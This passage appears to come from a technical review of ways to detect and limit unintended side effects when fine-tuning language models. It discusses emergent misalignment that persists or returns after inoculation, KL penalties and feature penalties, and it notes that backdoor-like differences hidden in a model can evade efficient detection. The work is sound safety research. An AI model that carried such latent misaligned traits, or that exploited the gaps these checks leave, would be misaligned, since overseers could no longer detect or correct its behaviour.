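|---|---|---|
| Overlap of circuits from the same condition | 39–80% | 79% |
| Overlap of circuits from different conditions | 37–76% | 21% |
| Transfer efficiency | 81–97% | −6% |

This control makes the main result much more convincing, but the circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits extracted from more common words reached only 71.7 per cent accuracy on rarer ones, while circuits from rarer words reached 92.1 per cent on more common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the circuits for rarer words being larger. That is plausible, since the pattern mostly reversed on a grammar task where those circuits were not consistently larger.

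The choice of test can also hide differences between circuits. When every outgoing connection from a selected component was kept, instead of only the selected connections, the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions rose by 22 to 85 points. Studies that compare whole attention heads, such as Haseeb and Tahir's study of emergent misalignment, may miss differences in how the heads connect.

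All of these comparisons were within one model. They show that different circuits are weak evidence of different mechanisms, but not that two separately trained models share a mechanism.

### Testing equivalence without naming the algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models use the same mechanism without having to describe either mechanism. The first step is to make variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task. If both models use the same mechanism, a model should resemble its own variants no more than it resembles the other model.

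Each of n rounds makes two comparisons, one starting from each model. A comparison counts as 1 if the model's activations are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to those of the other model, and as 0 otherwise. If s is the total, the score, called congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|

Suppose there are ten rounds, giving 20 comparisons. If a model is closer to its own variant in all 20, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0. If this happens in 10 of the 20, as expected by chance when the mechanisms are equivalent, the congruity is 1.

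Sun and Toneva checked the test on six hand-built methods for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. Congruity was high between models built on the same method, averaged 0.43 among the different sorting methods, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. On a task where a language model must identify which of two people received something, congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. Models within a family also share a design and much of their training data, so the scores may partly reflect those similarities.

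The test has two problems for a matched pair. First, it depends on knowing which components don't matter, and Makou and colleagues' results show how much this can vary between extractions. Second, two models fine-tuned from the same base may be more alike than either is to its own altered variants. Every comparison would then count as 0, so the formula would give a congruity of 0 even though the models are nearly identical. The developer should therefore look at s/n as well as the final score.

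### Checking a method where there is nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons found apparent task-related brain activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks need a similar check, because many of them produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

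The proposed control applies the same method to the trained network and to B random networks with the same architecture. The p-value is

(1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, the p-value is 5/101, or about 0.05.

In one experiment, simple classifiers used activations from BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Classifiers for every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on copies of BERT with random weights. For identifying parts of speech, only classifiers for BERT's middle layers did better than those for the random networks. The input words carry much of this information, and some of it remains after a network with random weights processes them. A classifier's success therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute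 the property during training.

A random network is too weak a control for the developer's question, since both fine-tuned models will differ from it in many ways. Two models trained on the same constitution with different seeds make a better control, as they do in model diffing. They can also expose artefacts of the method, such as shared features that crosscoders wrongly showed as exclusive to one model.

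Passing the control doesn't make an explanation unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which components A and B both copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Keeping only A reproduces every output, and so does keeping only B, so a search for the smallest circuit can return either. Forcing one component at a time to a chosen value resolves the ambiguity. When the input is 0, setting either A or B to 1 changes the output, so both belong in the explanation. A network with only A would give the same outputs, but it would fail if A were disabled, while the original network would still work through B.

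### What this means for a matched pair

Matched models that behave the same on the tested inputs may still have different mechanisms. The developer can look for a hidden difference by changing both models in the same way, such as by briefly fine-tuning them on confident medical answers, and then checking whether each still responds "I don't know" to questions it can't answer on other subjects.

Two circuits can look different without differing in any way that matters. The developer should first extract each model's circuit several times to see how much it varies. Since the two models have the same architecture, the developer can then test whether the connections selected in one also reproduce the behaviour in the other. If they do, and the models respond alike when disturbed, the difference between the circuits more likely came from the search program than from the new constitution.

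Whether a real difference in mechanism counts as a side effect depends on how the models will be used. A company that needs two assistants to behave alike can accept different mechanisms if the behaviour is the same wherever the assistants will be used, including after any planned training. A researcher who uses the pair to test a detector for some trait needs more than matching behaviour, because the detector might respond to the difference in mechanism instead of the trait. The same risk applies to 2vane's loyalty classifier.

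## What training constraints and proofs can bound

The developer in the constitution example can address side effects during training, before there are two finished models to compare. Some training methods penalise unwanted changes, or control which activations and weights the training data can affect. A few mathematical results go further and bound how much a property can differ between two models or two recipes.

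### Penalising changes on other prompts

The most direct method is an off-target penalty. The developer collects prompts on which the model should stay the same, such as recipes and sums, and adds a term to the loss:

L = L(task) + λ × average over x of KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p(·|x))

Here x is an off-target prompt, p₀ gives the original model's probabilities for each possible answer, p gives those of the model in training, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Both models in a matched pair need the same penalty, because adding it to only one recipe would change a second input.

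A small KL divergence from the original model limits the change in behaviour. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of answers to a prompt can change by at most √(KL/2), so at 0.02 nats the probability of a refusal can change by at most 10 percentage points. But the penalty applies only to the average divergence over a collection of prompts. An average of 0.02 allows one prompt in 100 to have a divergence of 2 while the others have none. On that prompt, an answer that the original model always gave could become only 14 per cent likely. The penalty also doesn't directly limit changes on prompts outside the collection.

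Soligo, Turner and colleagues used a KL penalty to study why narrow training has broad effects. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarises their explanation, which is that becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in one subject, and that the general solution is more stable. The penalty suppresses the general solution, but the misalignment spreads again after a little training without the penalty.

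A toy model with two weights shows how training on one subject can change advice on others. Weight u makes advice worse on every subject, while v makes it worse only on medical questions. Medical advice has a badness of 2u + v, and other advice has a badness of 2u. If the model is trained until medical advice has a badness of 2, the narrow solution is u = 0 and v = 2, at a distance of 2 from zero. Gradient descent from zero instead reaches u = 0.8 and v = 0.4, at a distance of only 0.89, because u moves twice as fast as v. Other advice then has a badness of 1.6. An off-target penalty holds u near zero, leaving only the narrow solution. If the developer then drops the penalty and continues training on data that make medical advice slightly worse, u starts growing again.

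Kaczér and colleagues tested a penalty that is calculated on the training data itself and also resists the intended change. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice. The penalty reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 19.8 to 1.6 per cent, but also reduced bad answers to medical questions from 51.7 to 35.8 per cent. It interfered more with learning a harmless task in which arithmetic symbols swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 per cent accuracy on the versions with swapped symbols, while training with the penalty reached at most 1 per cent. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. Most of these scores come from single runs, but the gaps on the arithmetic task are too large for that to matter much.

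Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods that use a limited amount of alignment data to prevent unwanted generalisation. A KL penalty on that data worked better than more sophisticated methods, while adding the data to the training mix wasn't enough. Kaczér and colleagues got their best results by mixing in safe examples, but they chose examples to which misaligned models assigned especially low probability. Azarbal and colleagues also found a consistent trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned, so a developer who uses a penalty should expect to lose some of the intended property.

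### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

A researcher who knows which internal concept carries a side effect can remove that concept from the activations while the model trains. Casademunt and colleagues introduced this method, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. At each training step, it subtracts the part of each activation that lies along the concept's direction, so training can't reduce the error by using that part.

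*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* applies the same operation to a set of directions for reckless character. These were found by comparing Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's activations on identical answers when the prompt described the speaker as reckless and when it described the speaker as cautious. Removing these directions throughout training on bad advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent.

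However, the method removed the intended property along with the side effect. The model's score for giving the bad advice it was trained to give fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The same method did not impair fine-tuning on a harmless task, which suggests that the model could still learn in general. Giving reckless advice on one subject may be part of the same character as the side effect.

Removing these directions from the gradient, so that the weights could not be updated along them, left the rate of misaligned answers almost unchanged, at 26.6 per cent compared with 26.7 per cent without the restriction. One possible reason is that a layer's existing weights can still produce activity along v when earlier layers send it different inputs. Restricting the directions in which weights can change is therefore a much weaker constraint than restricting what the model can represent.

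Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty instead of complete removal. They chose 20 sparse-autoencoder features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a fine-tuned one. If a feature has activity z₀ in the original model and z in the model being trained, and more activity means more misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)²

With z₀ = 2, an activity of 5 gets a penalty of 9 and an activity of 1 gets none. For features whose activity falls as misalignment rises, the penalty applies to activity below z₀ instead.

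Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six kinds of bad data, each time penalising the same features, which they had found using financial advice. Misalignment fell by 93 per cent on average, while the intended bad behaviour fell by about 4 per cent and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. In their comparison, this trade-off was better than that of a KL penalty.

Misalignment came back with more passes through the data, even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after the penalised one. They searched the same layer again and found other features that could produce misalignment. Penalising both sets kept the rate lower, so the extra training had apparently produced the same behaviour through features the first penalty didn't cover. The penalty limits 20 numbers inside the model, and keeping them all low doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is absent.

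### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the training data instead of the loss. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both. When they instead put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for testing, the resulting model answered in English but still often used capitals.

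Ren and Sutherland's equation for a training step may explain why this works. The size of the step depends on the error, and the instruction makes Spanish likely before any training. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 0.01 to 0.95, the error falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so training pushes the model toward Spanish about 20 times less. The instruction barely changes the error for capitals.

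Tan and colleagues also used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code and other data that cause emergent misalignment. This made the models much less misaligned in general, but they still learned the narrow behaviour. An instruction that mentioned errors in the code also worked, while a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors did not. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the instruction's meaning.

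The method can also affect the intended property. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also weakened the habit of using capitals, but not in a smaller Qwen model. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites a study in which fixed training prompts made both wanted and unwanted traits depend on features of the prompt. The instruction may also fail to bring out the unwanted trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that this often happened with instructions used to inoculate against emergent misalignment, possibly because the original model refused to follow them. It cites evidence that inoculation works better when the instruction brings out the trait strongly. A developer can check how strongly it does so before training.

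More seriously, the trait may still be there, as in the inoculated GPT-4.1 model that became misaligned again under harmless instructions. *Conditional misalignment* reports similar hidden behaviour after two other remedies, diluting the bad data and fine-tuning on good examples afterwards. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers tied misbehaviour to an invented token. Prompts that negated the inoculation instruction or replaced the token with English synonyms often still triggered the misbehaviour.

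*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the activations that test prompts produced with those from the inoculated training examples. The closer the activations were, the more strongly the trait returned, and this similarity predicted the result better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is only correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

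Suppose the developer's new principle makes answers longer, and the developer trains with the instruction "You give very long answers". Short answers in an ordinary test would be weak evidence that the side effect is gone. The developer should also test instructions such as "Be thorough" and "Don't give very long answers", and compare the results with those from the model trained under the old constitution.

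### Choosing which weights the data can change

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control where a network stores what it learns during training. The method blocks some gradients for each example so that the example can update only certain weights. If a researcher confines everything the model learns about one subject to a small group of weights, deleting that group should remove the subject from the model.

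Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They set aside some attention heads and hidden units for the subject to be removed, then treated the examples in three ways:

- Examples labelled as belonging to the subject could update only the reserved weights.
- For examples labelled as unrelated, the program set the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
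- Examples with uncertain labels could update everything.

After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At equal performance on other subjects, the model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles. One likely reason is that articles with other labels contain some biology, and the reserved weights absorb part of it. The method needed about 6 per cent more computation to learn general knowledge equally well.

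This produces an unusual matched pair, because the models before and after deletion come from a single run, so run-to-run variation can't explain a difference between them. It remains unclear whether only the intended property differs, because the deleted weights may have served other functions too. In experiments with two languages, some information still reached the wrong weights, though less did as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. It is unknown whether this trend continues up to models a thousand times larger.

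*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a less favourable result for an earlier form of gradient masking, meant to confine memorised text to certain units. The network generalised worse than an ordinary one even before anyone deleted those units, and deleting them did further damage. Shilov and colleagues reduce the damage from deletion by running the network without the reserved weights on unrelated examples, but they found that data filtering harmed general performance less than their method did when all the labels were correct.

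*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies selective gradient masking to models that already consist of many separate parts, called experts. It trains hazardous knowledge into removable experts while keeping the shared weights frozen. Both this version and the original method need training data that someone can sort by subject. A developer can separate biology data from the rest, but can hardly separate the data affected by a constitution that influences the wording of every answer.

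### Why a small adapter can have large effects

Developers sometimes expect a low-rank adapter to limit side effects because it has few weights. For an activation x, an adapter adds

ΔWx = B(Ax)

to the layer's output. If the columns of B are independent, this is zero only when Ax is zero, which means that x must be orthogonal to every row of A. Take an adapter of rank 1 whose A has the single row (0.6, 0.8). It has no effect on the activation (4, −3), because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 is zero. For (4, −2), the result is 0.8, so the adapter changes the output.

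In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the output of a rank-16 adapter depends on only 16 dimensions of the activation. An activation pointing in a random direction would have about 6 per cent of its length in those 16 dimensions. Real activations can have far more, because activations for different prompts have much in common and training can align A with what they share. A rank-1 adapter can then add nearly the same vector to every activation. Kaczér and colleagues cite experiments in which rank-1 adapters in a few layers caused emergent misalignment in models with as few as 500 million weights.

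A developer could use the same equation to guarantee that the model's answers to chosen prompts don't change, apart from rounding. If the rows of A in every adapted layer are orthogonal to all activations from those prompts, the first adapted layer gives the same output as before, so the next layer receives the same input, and so on through the last layer. But a few thousand tokens may produce activations that span all 4,096 dimensions, and then A must be zero. Applying the condition to only the most important dimensions allows the model to learn, but the guarantee is no longer exact.

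### Making a model compute through named concepts

Developers can also build concepts into a model's architecture instead of looking for them after training. In August 2026, the company Guide Labs described such a model, Steerling-8B. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain that its output passes through a fixed library of more than 33,000 concepts. The raw score for a possible token y is exactly

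ℓ(y) = Σ φ(c, y) + ρ(y)

where φ(c, y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is a residual that no named concept accounts for.

For two such models, the developer could subtract one sum from the other. Suppose the score for "sorry" at the start of an answer is 1.5 higher under the new constitution. Of that difference, 0.9 might come from a concept for uncertainty, 0.4 from one for medicine and 0.2 from the residual. The medical contribution would suggest a side effect to test. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives a similar breakdown, but its features come from a separate network that is trained afterwards and that the model doesn't use to compute its answers.

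The sum accounts for the whole difference in the score but doesn't limit which concepts change. An ordinary transformer computes how active each concept is, so one training change can affect thousands of concepts at once. Madsen and colleagues also warn of concept leakage, where a concept labelled "sports", for example, also carries hidden information about gender. Two models could then match on every label while using the concept differently. Separate training runs still produce different weights, and only the list of concepts and the way the model combines them stay fixed.

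By Guide Labs' own evaluation, Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The penalty from adding the concept layer also stayed small as the company trained larger models. If others confirm this, training matched pairs with this architecture would be practical, but the results might not carry over to ordinary models.

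### Limiting the effect of one training record

Differential privacy is the strongest general guarantee about changing one training record. Let M be a training procedure that involves randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every set S of possible models, and also with D and D′ exchanged. A small ε means that the record has little influence, and δ allows for a very small probability beyond that limit.

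With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an outcome's probability of 5 per cent can rise to at most 13.6 per cent (5 × 2.718) and fall to no less than 1.8 per cent. The outcome could be a model that refuses more than a tenth of medical questions, or one that flatters people in a particular profession. The theorem covers every such property, including those nobody has named or knows how to test for, whereas behavioural testing can't check them all because the list is endless.

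The same limit applies to averages. If models trained without the record refuse 5 per cent of requests on average, models trained with it refuse at most 13.6 per cent on average, so the treatment effect on refusals is at most 8.6 percentage points. The guarantee covers the distribution of models that training can produce, so two individual models may still differ widely by chance.

The usual training method enforces the limit at every update. The program computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens any that exceed a maximum length. With a maximum of 1, the gradient (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The program then sums the gradients, adds random noise and updates the weights. No example can change the sum by more than 1, and the noise hides most of that change. An accountant program calculates the total ε and δ over all updates.

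*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion weights that Google trained entirely in this way. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, changing one sequence could raise the probability of an outcome from 5 per cent to about 37 per cent. That limit is fairly loose for one sequence among billions, though the actual effect is probably much smaller.

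The guarantee also covers less than "one document" suggests. Google's calculation compares a dataset with a copy in which one sequence is blank. Replacing one sequence with another takes two such steps, which raises the factor to e⁴, or about 55. The probability of an outcome could then rise from 5 per cent to 98 per cent. The guarantee applies to sequences after packing, so adding a document near the start could shift the text in every later sequence. A document may also appear up to seven times in the training data, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately.

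VaultGemma was much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. It scored 11.2 per cent on a test of general knowledge, where Gemma 3 scored 39.8, and 51.8 per cent on easy science questions, where Gemma 3 scored 71.3. Some of this gap may be due to Gemma 3's newer design and training, since VaultGemma used the data and much of the design of Gemma 2. Google found no memorised training text in VaultGemma's output, but found some in the output of every ordinary Gemma model it tested.

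### Why the guarantee cannot single out side effects

The guarantee of differential privacy weakens quickly as more records change. If k records differ, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), and δ grows as well. The new constitution in the running example may change all 1,000 rewritten answers. With ε = 1 for each record, the factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to be a useful bound. To keep kε at 1, the developer would need an ε of 0.001 for each record, and the noise required would probably prevent the model from learning much from 1,000 examples.

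Even with unlimited data, the theorem could not limit unintended changes more tightly than the intended one, because it has one ε for all properties. Suppose the new constitution raises the chance of training a model with a high rate of admitted ignorance from 5 to 95 per cent. Any guarantee that permits this must have a total ε of at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. The same ε also permits the chance of training a model that refuses most medical questions to rise from 5 to 95 per cent.

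A small total ε therefore rules out any large effect, intended or not. With ε = 0.1, for example, changing a document can raise an outcome's probability from 5 per cent to at most 5.5 per cent. Such a bound can support the claim that the change made almost no difference to anything, but not the claim that a constitution greatly changed one property and left the rest alone.

### Proving that two networks agree

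Differential privacy compares training procedures. Formal equivalence checking compares two finished networks, f and g, and tries to prove that

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ m

for every input x in a chosen region. Unlike a test on sampled prompts or a replay of OPEN-1B's training, a successful proof covers how the networks behave on even the rarest input in the region.

Suppose a small network computes f(x) = 3 × max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and a second network, g, is the same except that the 3 becomes 3.1. A checker can prove that their outputs agree to within 0.1 for inputs between −1 and 1. The outputs are identical when x is negative, and differ by 0.1x, which is at most 0.1 on this range, when x is zero or more. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside the range, such as x = 100, where the outputs differ by 10.

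Each unit of the form max(0, z) creates two cases, depending on whether z is positive. Within any combination of cases, both networks are linear, so the largest difference is easy to find. But n units can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations, so 300 units allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Checkers rule out many combinations at once, but deciding whether two of these networks are equivalent is coNP-complete, and every known general method takes exponential time in the worst case.

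Comparing the networks unit by unit helps when their weights are similar, as with two models fine-tuned from the same base. In the example, f ranges from 0 to 3 and g from 0 to 3.1, so treating them separately gives a limit of 3.1 on their difference. Tracking the difference through the calculation gives a limit of 0.1. The method helps much less with two models trained from different random weights, whose units don't correspond.

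Researchers have mostly used these checkers on small networks, such as aircraft collision-avoidance controllers with 300 hidden units and digit classifiers with a few thousand. A language model with billions of weights is far beyond that scale, and its attention layers multiply activations together, which makes the cases harder to analyse. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic must also allow for rounding.

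A faster checker wouldn't settle the specificity claim either. The developer wants the two models to differ only on questions they can't answer, so the checker needs an exact way to separate prompts where an assistant should admit ignorance from all others, and no one has one. Researchers have also shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find certain differences deliberately hidden in a model.
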